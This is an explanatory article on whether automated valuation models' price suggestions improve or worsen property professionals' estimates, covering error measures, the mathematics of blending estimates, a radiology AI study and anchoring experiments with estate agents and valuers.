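# When algorithmic price suggestions improve or worsen expert property valuations

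## How property prices are estimated and how advice is tested

Property valuation means estimating what a home or other building would sell for. Estate agents do this to advise sellers and buyers. Appraisers, known in Britain as valuers, do it mostly for lenders and others who need a formal figure. Both now work alongside automated valuation models, statistical or machine-learning programs that estimate a price from data on past sales and property features.

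A suggestion is a model's price that a professional sees before giving the final figure, and that figure is an assisted estimate. An unaided estimate is made without seeing the model's price, though the professional may have used maps, sales records and other tools. Few researchers have tested whether suggestions make working professionals' estimates more accurate. *Evaluating human–machine collaboration through a comparative analysis* (Kmen, Navratil and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test, which had 13 participants, all in Vienna.

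### What agents and appraisers estimate

An appraiser estimates market value. *Red Book Global Standards incorporating IVS*, published by the British-based surveyors' body RICS, adopts the international definition, which is the amount for which a property should change hands on a given date between a willing buyer and a willing seller, at arm's length, after proper marketing, with neither side under compulsion. *Boosting the Accuracy of Commercial Real Estate Appraisals* (Deppner, von Ahlefeldt-Dehn and colleagues, 2023) quotes the United States definition from federal lending rules, which refers to "the most probable price" in a competitive and open market. Both definitions describe a hypothetical sale under fair conditions, and the actual sale may differ.

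An agent has the more practical job of estimating what a home will probably sell for and advising the owner on a list price. The Texas appraisal regulator, TALCB, tells agents in *When talking about value choose your words carefully* that they may estimate a likely sale price in a "comparative market analysis" but may not offer an opinion of value, which requires an appraiser's licence. Massachusetts is looser. *RE62RC25*, a course outline for agents there, defines the same analysis as an opinion of market value by someone who is not a licensed appraiser.

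The two targets are usually close. They differ when, for example, the seller has to move within a month, which an agent must take into account but an appraiser ignores. An experiment that scores everyone against the sale price therefore tests agents on their everyday task, but appraisers on a slightly unfamiliar one.

### Working from comparable sales

Deppner and colleagues describe three traditional valuation methods. The income approach values a building by its expected rent, and the cost approach values it by the cost of rebuilding it. The sales comparison approach, the natural choice for an ordinary home, starts from the recent sale prices of similar homes nearby.

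In *From human business to machine learning*, Stang, Krämer and colleagues (2022) turned sales comparison into a computer program with explicit steps, using records of about 1.2 million German homes. For each home to be valued, the program kept only records within 20 kilometres, in the same type of area, no more than five years old, and matching in property type, use and basement. It dropped any home whose condition or quality grade differed by more than one step. It then scored the rest for similarity in distance, floor area, plot size, age and surroundings, and averaged the values of the five most similar homes, the minimum number German law requires for a valuation by this method.

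Unlike the program, a human appraiser adjusts the price of each comparable sale, taking a little off if only the sold flat has a balcony, for example, or adding a little if only the flat being valued has a lift. Deppner and colleagues see a weakness in this approach because the adjustments rest on personal opinion where similar sales are scarce, and past sales lag behind a changing market.

### How an automated valuation model works

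The International Valuation Standards, *IVS* (2024), define an automated valuation model as a calculation in which no valuer applies professional judgement, whether in choosing the inputs or reviewing the outputs. The two main ways to build one are regression and boosted decision trees.

Regression treats a price as the sum of amounts for each feature. A program finds the amounts that best fit thousands of past sales. Suppose these are €5,000 per square metre and €30,000 for a lift. A 70-square-metre flat with a lift is then valued at €350,000 plus €30,000, or €380,000. But a lift is worth more on the fifth floor than on the first, and a plain regression misses this unless an analyst adds the combination of lift and floor by hand. Stang and colleagues counted 630 possible pairs among their 36 variables, for each of 327 districts.

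A decision tree sorts homes by yes-or-no questions (over 80 square metres? built after 2000?) and gives every home in a final group the same price. One small tree gives only a crude estimate, so boosting combines many. The program fits a tree, calculates its errors, fits a second tree to those errors, and adds a portion of the second tree's correction to the first estimate. It repeats this hundreds of times. The trees account for combinations of features, such as whether there is a lift and which floor the home is on, without anyone specifying them.

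Neither kind of model can use information that nobody recorded. A visitor may notice a view over a park, a bar downstairs or a worn-out kitchen that is missing from the data. A property's condition may or may not be recorded. The German records included a condition grade, while most of the 165 features in the Vienna model described the location. Information about a property that the person has and the model lacks is usually called *private information*. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) created such gaps in a house-price experiment by withholding from the model the features that best predicted price on their own. An unusual property is one whose features or price are so far from the model's training data that the model's error is large.

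The data also omit whether the seller was in a hurry, but this gap is different because haste changes the sale price without changing the property's market value.

### Three measures on one flat

Say the 70-square-metre flat sells for €400,000. An agent had first put it at €440,000, then saw the model's €380,000 and settled on €410,000.

| Estimate | Price | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, unaided | €440,000 | 10% |
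| Model's suggestion | €380,000 | 5% |
| Agent, assisted | €410,000 | 2.5% |

The error column gives the gap between estimate and sale price as a percentage of the sale price, ignoring sign. For the assisted estimate, that is 10,000 divided by 400,000, or 2.5%. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average of these errors over all the flats in a test.

Stang and colleagues found a MAPE of 21.3% for their comparable-sales program, 17.4% for regression and 14.7% for boosted trees, although regression did better in some districts with few records. They compared the programs' estimates with appraisers' valuations, so the percentages measure how far the estimates were from those valuations rather than from market prices. They also warn that MAPE doesn't distinguish overvaluation from undervaluation, which matters to a lender, who stands to lose more from overvaluation.

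*Weight of advice* is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards a suggestion, as a share of the distance between the two. The agent moved €30,000 of a possible €60,000, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of zero means that the person ignored the suggestion, and one means that they adopted it. The weight does not show whether the move improved the estimate. If the flat had sold for €450,000, the same move would have increased the agent's error from €10,000 to €40,000. Overreliance means giving a suggestion more weight than its accuracy warrants, and underreliance means giving it less, so identifying either requires knowing the model's accuracy as well as the weight. The measure is also unreliable when the suggestion is close to the first estimate. For example, someone who moves €3,000 towards a figure €1,000 away has a weight of 3.

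*Complementarity* means that the assisted estimate is more accurate than both the person alone and the model alone. This flat meets that definition, since the assisted error of 2.5% is below both 5% and 10%. But one flat proves little, and *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity relative to a task and a whole set of cases, which means a pairing either achieves it across those cases or does not.

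Researchers can also measure how much a person and a model together outperform the better of the two alone. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports a stock-ordering experiment in which higher scores are better. People working with a language model averaged 0.534, against 0.484 for the better of person and model alone, a gain of about 10%. The "human-only" participants already had a formula's recommendation. In such studies, "alone" means without the particular model being tested, much as a property agent's unaided estimate may draw on a sales database.

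### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Suppose the agent had been more stubborn and stopped at €428,000, an error of 7%. The suggestion would still have helped, since the agent's unaided error was 10%. But the model's error was only 5%, so the agent would have made its estimate worse, and there would be no complementarity either. The same numbers could support a headline that the model improves agents' valuations or one that agents worsen the model's.

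An agent who sees the model's estimate can also be more accurate than the model but less accurate than they would have been without it. This would happen if the model's error were 12%, the unaided agent's 10% and the assisted agent's 11%.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives separate conditions for each comparison. Under some of these conditions, the assisted person outperforms the unaided person, while the model alone outperforms both. The pattern therefore does not depend on the invented figures.

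Whether to compare advised valuers with unaided valuers or with the model alone depends on which alternative is realistic. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024), a study of people marking faces in images, argues that when the stakes rule out leaving the task to the machine, the comparison that matters is with the unaided person. Formal valuation is partly in that position. Under the RICS standards, a model's output does not count as a written valuation until a valuer has applied professional judgement to it. But a lender that could lawfully use the model's figure unchanged needs to know whether the professional adds anything to the model. Stang and colleagues reported in 2022 that most countries let lenders use the models only in a supporting role, and that regulators were discussing whether to allow wider use.

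### Why the sale price is an imperfect standard

All these errors are calculated by treating the sale price as the true value. But the definition of market value assumes willing parties, proper marketing and no compulsion, and real sales break each of those conditions.

If the owner instead sells the same flat to a nephew for €320,000, the assisted estimate of €410,000 is 28% out rather than 2.5%, and a careless guess of €330,000 looks excellent. Something similar may have happened in Vienna, where Kmen and colleagues found that one of the flats had sold at an unusually low price, so most of the experts who agreed with the model appeared badly wrong.

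Researchers can exclude suspect sales before testing a model, as the Vienna team did with subsidised and investor purchases. Excluding sales afterwards because the model's estimate was far off is riskier, since researchers cannot tell from the price alone why the estimate was wrong. The sale may have been unusual, in which case dropping it is fair. But the flat may instead have a defect that the model had no data on, and dropping it would then hide a failure of the model.

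Appraisals are an imperfect substitute for sale prices. Deppner and colleagues found that for 47% of 12,956 American commercial properties, the last appraisal before the sale exactly equalled the sale price. They interpret this as a sign that the parties had already agreed on the price. The share was about a third among Dutch appraisals, according to a central bank report cited in Ortec Finance's *Out of sample voorspelling van woningprijzen*. Ortec Finance supplies automated valuation models, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. Judging appraisers by such records would credit them with accuracy that came from copying the agreed price. Earlier studies of American commercial property, reviewed by Deppner and colleagues, found an average gap of roughly 9% to 13% between appraisal and sale price. This is only a rough guide to homes, but it suggests how much error is normal among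 professionals.

Odd prices tend to even out over hundreds of sales, but they do not over five. With so few sales, how much harm one odd price does depends on how the experimenter sets up the test.

### How researchers arrange the tests

Researchers most often ask the same person to price the same property twice, before and after seeing the suggestion. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reuses data from one such experiment, in which each participant priced 12 houses unaided and then revised all 12 estimates with a model's help. Weight of advice can be calculated directly from the first estimate, the suggestion and the final estimate for each house. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), which appears to use the same experiment, reports that the average percentage error fell by about 6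 points between rounds when participants saw one of the models without an explanation.

Some of that fall might have come from a second look alone. Every participant received a model's help in the second round, so there is no comparison group that revised without it. The study also differs from practice because participants committed to a number before seeing the model's suggestion. They may treat it quite differently from an agent who sees the model's price first and is open to anchoring, the pull of a number seen beforehand.

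Randomly assigning people to price homes either with or without the suggestion avoids both problems. Everyone prices the same homes once, and an unusually low sale price counts against both groups, though it still favours whichever group guesses lower. This design needs many participants because people differ a good deal in skill. With a dozen professionals split into two groups, one poor valuer could decide the result. The people who see the suggestion also give no estimate beforehand, so researchers can't tell how far it moved any one of them.

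With only 13 experts, Kmen and colleagues had each one work under every condition, with a different set of five flats in each condition. Each expert's valuations can therefore be compared across conditions, and no one is merely revising an earlier answer. But the flats may not have been equally hard to value. If the five that came with a suggestion included more awkward ones, or the one odd sale, the resulting errors would be wrongly attributed to the suggestion. This problem would largely disappear if half the experts priced one set with the suggestion and the other set without it, while the other half did the reverse. In Vienna, all 13 saw the same five flats with the suggestion, so the study cannot separate the suggestion's effect from the difficulty of those flats.

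## What theory predicts when experts blend a model's estimate with their own

An agent who sees a model's suggestion and settles on a figure between it and their own is in effect taking a weighted average of two estimates. Whether that average is more accurate than both estimates depends on how large their errors are and how often the agent and the model make the same mistake.

### When an average beats both estimates

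Let h be the typical size of the expert's error and m the typical size of the model's, both as percentages of the sale price. Typical size here means the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared error over many homes. This measure gives large errors more weight than MAPE does. If the errors follow a bell curve, MAPE is about four-fifths of the root mean square. Let r be the correlation between the two errors, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together.

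If the final price gives the model a weight of w and the expert's own figure the rest, the average squared error of the blend is

(1 − w)²h² + w²m² + 2w(1 − w)·r·h·m

The last term is the cost of shared mistakes. Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the weight that makes it smallest:

w = (h² − r·h·m) / (h² + m² − 2r·h·m)

Suppose the expert's error is 12%, the model's is 9% and the correlation is 0.3. Then h² is 144, m² is 81 and r·h·m is 32.4. The best weight on the model is 111.6 divided by 160.2, or about 0.7. With that weight the average squared error is about 66, and its square root is 8.1%. The blend is more accurate than both, even though the expert is less accurate than the model, because the expert is sometimes too high where the model is too low and the errors partly cancel.

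The more the two share their mistakes, the less there is to cancel.

| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the model | Error of the blend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 7.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 8.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 8.8% |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 9.0% |

An average of the two estimates can beat both only if the correlation between their errors is lower than the smaller error divided by the larger. With an error of 9 for the model and 12 for the expert, that limit is 0.75, and at that correlation the expert adds nothing. Some correlation is inevitable in property, since the expert and the model rely on many of the same past sales. An unusually high or low sale price adds to the correlation, because it makes both estimates look wrong in the same direction.

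The exact weight matters little on ordinary homes. With a correlation of 0.3, any weight between about 0.4 and 1 gives a smaller error than either the expert or the model alone, and an even split gives an error of 8.5%.

These predictions assume that neither the expert nor the model is too high or too low on average, that the sizes of their errors and the correlation between them are known and are the same for every home, and that the expert has formed their own estimate without being influenced by the model's. The figures are invented, and few valuers have enough records of their unaided estimates to calculate real ones for themselves.

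### One bad suggestion in four

The assumption most likely to fail is that the model is equally reliable on every home. For example, the model might treat a converted chapel as an ordinary house and price such homes 25% too low on average, with the usual 9% scatter around that. An expert who has been inside would be no less accurate than usual.

If the chapel sells for €400,000, the model's price will be around €300,000. An expert whose own estimate was exactly right but who gave the model its usual weight of 0.7 would arrive at €330,000, which is 17.5% too low. Once the ordinary scatter in both estimates is included, the typical error is about 19%, compared with 12% for the expert alone.

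The expert alone has a squared error of 144 on every home. The blend's squared error is about 66 on an ordinary home, a gain of 78, and about 372 on an unusual one, a loss of 228. One unusual home cancels the gain on about three ordinary ones, so a fixed-weight blend does worse than the expert alone once about one home in four is unusual. With absolute errors, which MAPE uses, the break-even point is slightly higher, at about 28%.

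The break-even point is much more sensitive to the size of the model's error. If the model values unusual homes 15% too low, the fixed weight does worse only when those homes make up more than about 70% of the total, but if it values them 40% too low, 10% is enough.

An expert who expected this many bad suggestions could trust the model less on every home. The table compares this strategy with others when one home in four is unusual.

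| Approach | Ordinary homes | Unusual homes | All homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 12.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Weight of 0.7 on every home | 8.1% | 19.3% | 12.0% |
| Weight of 0.35 on every home | 9.2% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| Weight of 0.7 on ordinary homes, 0 on unusual ones | 8.1% | 12.0% | 9.3% |

A weight of 0.35 is the best single weight for this mix, and it improves on the expert alone. But the gain on ordinary homes is smaller than it could be, because the same weight must also limit errors on unusual ones. An expert who can tell the two apart can avoid this compromise by using a different weight for each.

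### Why private information changes the weight

Telling them apart usually takes private information, such as knowing about the conversion or having smelled the damp. This information must be missing from the model, however important it is to the price. A worn-out kitchen is a reason to depart from a model that has no record of condition, but a poor reason if the model already includes a condition grade. Conversely, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* theorizes that the amount of information a recommendation adds to what the person already has is one of the two main factors in whether it helps.

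Private information can also make the expert more precise. An agent who sold the identical flat upstairs last month might be accurate to within about 6% rather than 12%. With the model's error still at 9% and the correlation at 0.3, the best weight on the model then falls from 0.70 to 0.23. For an agent working in an unfamiliar district, with a typical error of 18%, the best weight rises to 0.89, so no single weight suits both agents.

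When the expert knows what the model has missed, correcting the model's price works better than changing its weight. If comparable sales show that a conversion like the chapel's adds about €100,000, the expert can add that amount to the suggestion and then blend as usual. An accurate correction brings the error on the chapel back down to about 8%, compared with 12% if the expert ignores the suggestion.

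### Naive advice weighting

People may not work this way. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) proposes that people take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, with the same weights every time, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. The paper calls this naive advice weighting.

An agent who always splits the difference between their own estimate and the model's can adjust the model's price too much for some flats and too little for others. Suppose the agent values two flats at €440,000 each and the model values both at €380,000, so the agent settles on €410,000 for each. The first flat is ordinary, and the agent knows nothing special about it. Their higher figure is mostly noise, so they should have stayed close to €380,000. The second has a roof terrace worth €60,000 that is missing from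 the model's data, so they should have kept their own figure of €440,000.

This prediction is more specific than saying that people trust models too much or too little, because it has the same person doing both. Their average weight on the model's estimate may still look sensible. Researchers have measured the weights that lay people give to suggested flat prices, but they can't detect this pattern from an average weight unless they also separate the cases by what the person knows.

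Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the idea online by asking participants to predict demand for 20 products while showing them an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by between 20% and 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which features the algorithm used, without explaining how it worked, and error fell by 25%. In a third, they steered participants away from averaging and towards adjusting the algorithm's figure based only on their private information, and error fell by 34%.

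The third experiment resembles the chapel correction. It is encouraging because a valuer could follow the same instruction to start from the model's price and change it only for something the model had no data on. But the participants were recruited online and predicted product demand, and a working valuer may already think in adjustments, as appraisers do with comparable sales. The Vienna experiment included both ordinary and unusual flats, so it allows a small check on property experts.

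### What happened when radiologists saw a model's predictions

The best-known test of whether professionals combine the two sources correctly comes from medicine. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays and state how likely it was that each patient had various conditions. The algorithm had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. The patient's clinical history, including the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results, was therefore private information to the radiologists, which the researchers could show or withhold.

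The radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the algorithm's predictions, with the patient's history, or with both. Most of them read a different set of 15 patients in each condition, and the researchers randomised the patients and the order. Randomising avoids the problem in Vienna, where the suggestion always came with the same five flats. Another 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. A final group of 35 read 50 patients first without the algorithm and then with it.

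Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the study used the judgment of a panel of five experienced specialists as its standard. Accuracy in this study means agreement with the panel.

The radiologists had much to gain from the algorithm's predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the algorithm scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical blend of its predictions and the radiologists' unaided ones scored 0.88. When the radiologists could see the algorithm's predictions, their own answers were about 18% closer to them, but on average no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history did reduce their average distance from the panel's verdict, by 4%.

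There was no average effect because gains and losses cancelled out. Seeing the prediction improved radiologists' assessments when the algorithm gave a condition a very low probability, and worsened them when the probability was intermediate. It also helped radiologists who had been uncertain and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes, one of which is underreliance. They estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source of evidence, on a scale where correct use would be 1 for both. The radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the algorithm's prediction 0.26. Underreliance alone cannot explain the harm, because someone who adjusts an estimate in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the truth than if they hadn't adjusted it.

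The other mistake is to treat the algorithm's prediction as fresh evidence when it comes from the same X-ray. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition, and a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 60%. The algorithm's prediction is 30%. Taken by itself, that points towards disease, because it is three times the normal rate. With the estimated weights, a radiologist who treats it as fresh evidence would raise their estimate to about 67%. But the algorithm's lower figure is based on the same shadow, so it may well be a reason to lower the estimate. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a radiologist making this mistake would move in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, seeing the prediction did make the radiologists less accurate.

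The finding that the algorithm made no difference on average is better supported than the account of the two mistakes, because it comes directly from the randomised comparison. The account of the mistakes depends on a statistical model that the researchers had not preregistered.

The algorithm did help 48% of the radiologists, but neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones. Martin (2026) reports in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* that a better predictor was how well radiologists judged their own accuracy. This fits the formula, because experts need to know the size of their own error to choose the right weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) reach a similar conclusion from a fact-checking experiment, in which people underused the AI's predictions mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, and less because they distrusted the AI.

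The weight experts give a model's estimate may also change as they use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced a tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the tool flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. An experiment on people new to a tool could therefore overstate how much experts will underrely on it in the long run. However, the increase in agreement does not by itself show that the radiologists became more accurate, and patient mortality did not change.

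### What carries over to property

The radiology result shows that professional training doesn't guarantee that people will combine two sources well. It also shows that an average effect near zero can hide large effects in both directions, which is a reason to look at ordinary and unusual homes separately. Other parts of the result apply less readily to property valuation.

Two pieces of evidence for a disease can justify more confidence than either does alone, so a radiologist who counts the same evidence twice can arrive at a probability higher than both initial estimates. A weighted average of two prices, by contrast, always lies between them. In the example with errors of 12% and 9%, an expert who wrongly assumed the errors were uncorrelated would choose a weight of 0.64 instead of 0.70, and the blended error would barely change. Double counting is a greater risk when a valuer adjusts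 the model's price instead of averaging it with their own. If the model's price already reflects noise from a busy road and the valuer subtracts another €20,000 for it, the final valuation counts the noise twice.

The algorithm in the X-ray study also gave a probability, which indicated how certain its prediction was. A single price doesn't indicate this, so a valuer has less warning that a suggestion is weak. The radiologists' private information was a page of notes on the patient's history, which brought a 4% improvement. A valuer may have walked through the home, which could help far more on an unusual property.

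The same caution applies to the study's practical advice. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most X-rays should go either to the algorithm alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. For property, this would mean letting the model price ordinary homes and sending unusual ones to an expert who does not see its estimate. The homes would have to be sorted beforehand. The study sorted X-rays using the algorithm's predicted probabilities, but a price estimate alone does not give enough information to sort homes.

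### Results across many tasks

Results in other fields resemble those in radiology. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues statistically pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but no better than AI alone, MIT Sloan reports, so complementarity was not the norm. The tasks included predicting house prices, according to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), but an average over so many different tasks is weak evidence about any one of them. The experiments also predate today's AI systems.

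*Fostering human learning* argues that researchers should test whether people learn to use AI better. Such learning depends on feedback, which some property experts get more reliably than others. An agent finds out what the home sold for, often months later. An appraiser who values a home for a refinancing may never find out what it would sell for, because there is no sale.

A formula can also do the blending. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) had people and machines answer the same questions separately and recorded how confident each was. A regression then estimated how much weight to give each one's answers, with confident answers counting for more. This method works only if more confident answers tend to be more accurate and people and machines make different mistakes.

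In one task, neuroscientists and language models had to tell the genuine summary of a study from an altered copy. The models were slightly better, yet adding a human improved every team of models. The gain from adding a human was no longer reliable when the researchers ignored confidence. Adding a human also helped in a second task, recognising blurred images, but confidence made no difference there.

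In a property version, the valuer would give a price and a margin of error before seeing the suggestion. The weight would then be calculated for that home, so nobody would have to judge it by eye. An agent who had just sold the flat upstairs would get more weight than one in an unfamiliar district. However, valuers would have to report their margins honestly, and both tasks that Yáñez and colleagues used involved choosing between fixed answers rather than estimating a price. They also deliberately chose language models that were not far better than the humans, because a person may have nothing to add to a vastly better model. The same limit applies to the formula for prices. If the model's error fell to 3% while the expert's stayed at 12%, a blend could beat the model only if the correlation between their errors was below 0.25.

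## Anchoring in professional valuations and software built to reduce it

The averaging formula requires independent estimates from the expert and the model. An agent who sees the model's price before looking at the flat may never form an independent estimate. The price may affect which past sales the agent treats as comparable, or how soon the agent stops adjusting. This influence is called anchoring when it is stronger than the information in the price justifies. Researchers have looked for anchoring in property professionals since the 1980s, but they used list prices, book values and other valuers' figures, so their results don't apply directly to model prices.

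### A house tour in Tucson

Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale ran the best-known experiment in 1987. Plous's textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes how dozens of estate agents toured one of two houses for sale in Tucson, Arizona. One had an official appraisal of $74,900 and the other $135,000. Each agent had 20 minutes in the house and a ten-page packet of the information agents normally use, including details of recent sales and other homes for sale nearby.

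The packets for each house were identical except for the list price, which was 11% to 12% below the appraisal, 4% below, 4% above, or 11% to 12% above, depending on the agent. The agents then estimated the appraised value, a suitable advertised price, a reasonable price to pay, and the lowest offer they would accept as the seller. The table gives their average estimates of the more expensive house's appraised value.

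| List price in the packet | Average estimate | Gap from the $135,000 appraisal |
|---|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,204 | −15.4% |
| $129,900 | $126,772 | −6.1% |
| $139,900 | $125,041 | −7.4% |
| $149,900 | $128,754 | −4.6% |

For the same house, agents who saw a list price $30,000 higher gave an average estimate $14,550 higher. Most of that increase came between the lowest list price and the next, and agents who saw $139,900 gave a slightly lower average than those who saw $129,900. The agents were spread over two houses and four list prices, so each average comes from a small group, and the overall effect of list price is more trustworthy than the exact pattern.

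The agents who saw the highest list price came closest to the appraisal, and those who saw the lowest were furthest from it, although both list prices were wrong by about 11%. Every group's average was below the appraisal, so a list price that was too high happened to push the agents' estimates in the right direction. Whether anchoring makes an estimate worse depends on what the estimate would have been without the anchor. This experiment can't show that, because every agent saw a list price.

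Researchers usually summarise such results with the anchoring index, which is the difference between two groups' average estimates divided by the difference between the numbers they saw. An index of zero means the number had no influence, and 100% means the estimates moved as much as the number did. A Learning Day's *On Anchoring Effects in Negotiations* (2012), a blog post on Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, reports his figures for the experiment as 41% for the agents and 48% for business students who did the same task.

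The agents therefore look slightly more resistant than the students, but the difference is small. For the more expensive house, the agents' index ranges from 42% to 53% depending on which of the four estimates is used. That 11-point range is larger than the seven-point difference between agents and students.

The agents and students differed more in what they said afterwards. When Northcraft and Neale asked the agents for their top three considerations, only one in ten mentioned the list price. Kahneman writes that the agents took pride in their ability to ignore it, while the students conceded that it had influenced them. A popular retelling on interest.co.nz reports that 81% of the agents and 63% of the non-professionals said the list price had no effect on them. Plous suggests that some agents may have been reluctant to admit relying on someone else's price, but that many were probably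 unaware that they had done so. Either way, asking valuers is a poor way to find out whether a model's price influenced them.

### Familiar and unfamiliar areas

An earlier valuation by another professional ought to be more persuasive to appraisers than a list price, which comes from a seller who would like a high one. In *An Investigation into the Impact of Previous Expert Value Estimates*, Diaz (1997) expected to find strong evidence that appraisers would follow such a valuation. He asked apprentice and expert appraisers to value a vacant tract of industrial land, and gave some of them an anonymous expert's estimate. The groups differed in the direction expected from anchoring, but the difference was not statistically significant.

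Diaz and Hansz (1997), in *How valuers use the value opinions of others*, then tested valuers in an unfamiliar area. A control group, also unfamiliar with the area, saw no earlier estimate. This time the anonymous expert's figure influenced the valuations.

It is plausible that local knowledge protects valuers from anchoring, but these two experiments do not establish it. The pull in the first experiment was too small to distinguish from chance, which does not show that it was zero. To show that familiarity makes the difference, a researcher would have to randomly assign valuers to familiar and unfamiliar areas within one experiment and compare the two pulls.

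Even if the difference is real, it may not reflect a bias. Under the averaging formula, valuers should give another informed estimate more weight in areas they do not know, where their own errors are larger. Valuers who defer to a colleague's figure only in unfamiliar areas are doing roughly that, so evidence that the figure influenced them does not establish that they gave it too much weight.

Some experiments provide better evidence of a bias. Diaz and Wolverton (1998), in *A Longitudinal Examination of the Appraisal Smoothing Hypothesis*, asked expert appraisers from Atlanta to value a hypothetical apartment project in Phoenix. Eight months later, they updated their valuations to reflect changes in the market and the property, while a separate group of Atlanta experts valued the updated project from scratch. The first group adjusted too little from their original figures. The second group's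 valuations provide a benchmark, which the experiments with an anonymous expert's figure lacked.

This result also suggests a drawback to reducing anchoring by having valuers write down their own price before they see the model's. Their first estimate is independent of the model, but they may then be reluctant to change it. A test that asks people to price a home before and after seeing a suggestion could therefore make them look more resistant to the model than they would be at work.

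Knowing a price can also distort the evidence a valuer collects. Gallimore and Wolverton (1997), in *Price‐knowledge‐induced bias*, ran experiments with appraisers in the United States and valuers in Britain. In both countries, knowing a price could bias the final estimate and lead the valuer to choose comparable sales that were not the best available.

Choosing comparable sales that match a model's price could do more harm than simple averaging. Suppose a model prices a flat at €380,000, and ten recent sales nearby range from €370,000 to €450,000. A valuer with the model's figure in mind might choose the three sales closest to it. Those sales would seem to confirm the model's price, making the valuer more confident without any independent reason. In the formula, this raises the correlation between the expert's errors and the model's, so blending the two estimates improves accuracy less.

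### A survey of 170 Polish specialists

Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues (2026), in *The Anchoring Effect in Real Estate Decisions*, tested 170 property specialists in Poland, of whom 45% held a valuation licence and 49% worked as agents. To choose the anchors, the researchers first asked four licensed valuers and an academic to value a flat from a short description of it and its local market. Their valuations averaged 217,000 złoty, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 13,000. The researchers set the anchors six standard deviations below and above the average, at 139,000 and 295,000 złoty.

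Everyone in the main survey then read the same description with one extra sentence, which gave one of the two anchors as the proposed price. The 90 people who saw the lower price valued the flat at 195,882 złoty on average, and the 80 who saw the higher price valued it at 267,508. The anchoring index is

(267,508 − 195,882) / (295,000 − 139,000) = 71,626 / 156,000 = 0.46, or 46%

Every extra 100 złoty in the proposed price added about 46 złoty to the average valuation, an anchoring index of about 46%. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* (Da Silva, Matsushita and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger index of 67% for estate agents.

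A few very high answers, the highest 550,000 złoty, inflate the Polish figure. Using the medians of 190,000 and 252,750 instead of the averages lowers the index to 40%. The effect was also larger in the higher group, whose average was about 51,000 above the five experts' figure, than in the lower group, whose average was about 21,000 below it. Kazak and colleagues point out that estimates can't fall below zero but have no upper limit.

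The two groups also differed in their qualifications. Of the people who saw the higher price, 54% had a valuation licence, compared with 38% of those who saw the lower one, and the study includes no description of random assignment. Differences between the groups might explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. About three-quarters of the people shown the lower price gave a figure below 219,000 złoty, while about three-quarters of those shown the higher price gave one above 224,000.

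Kazak and colleagues conclude that anchoring affected people regardless of their experience, but their main test cannot show this. They combined the group shown a low price with the group shown a high price, then looked for a correlation between experience and valuation error, counting overvaluations as positive and undervaluations as negative. If veterans ignored the proposed price and beginners followed it, beginners would have negative errors in the low-price group and positive errors in the high-price group. These would partly cancel, so the correlation could be close to zero even if experience mattered a great deal. Calculating separate anchoring indexes for beginners and veterans would be a better test.

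The Polish respondents had little other information. They did not visit the flat, and the description gave no specific location, so that local knowledge would not affect their answers. The anchoring index was nearly as high in Tucson, even though agents there could walk around a real house and had ten pages of evidence.

### Arbitrary numbers and informative ones

The clearest demonstrations of anchoring use a number that is plainly irrelevant to the estimate. Plous describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) in which a wheel of fortune stopped at either 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Dividing the 20-point difference between the medians by the 55-point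 difference between the anchors gives an anchoring index of 36%.

Kazak and colleagues cite an example of anchoring in property valuation from a historical study of an 1875 property survey in Istanbul. According to the study, door numbers influenced the official valuations of otherwise identical properties, even though the numbers carried no information about value.

A list price is less clear-cut because sellers and their agents usually set it with local prices in mind, and some may consult an online estimate first. The Tucson agents had no reason to suspect that researchers had altered the list price in their packet, so some of their movement towards it was probably a reasonable response to what looked like evidence. The experiment cannot separate this response from anchoring in the strict sense.

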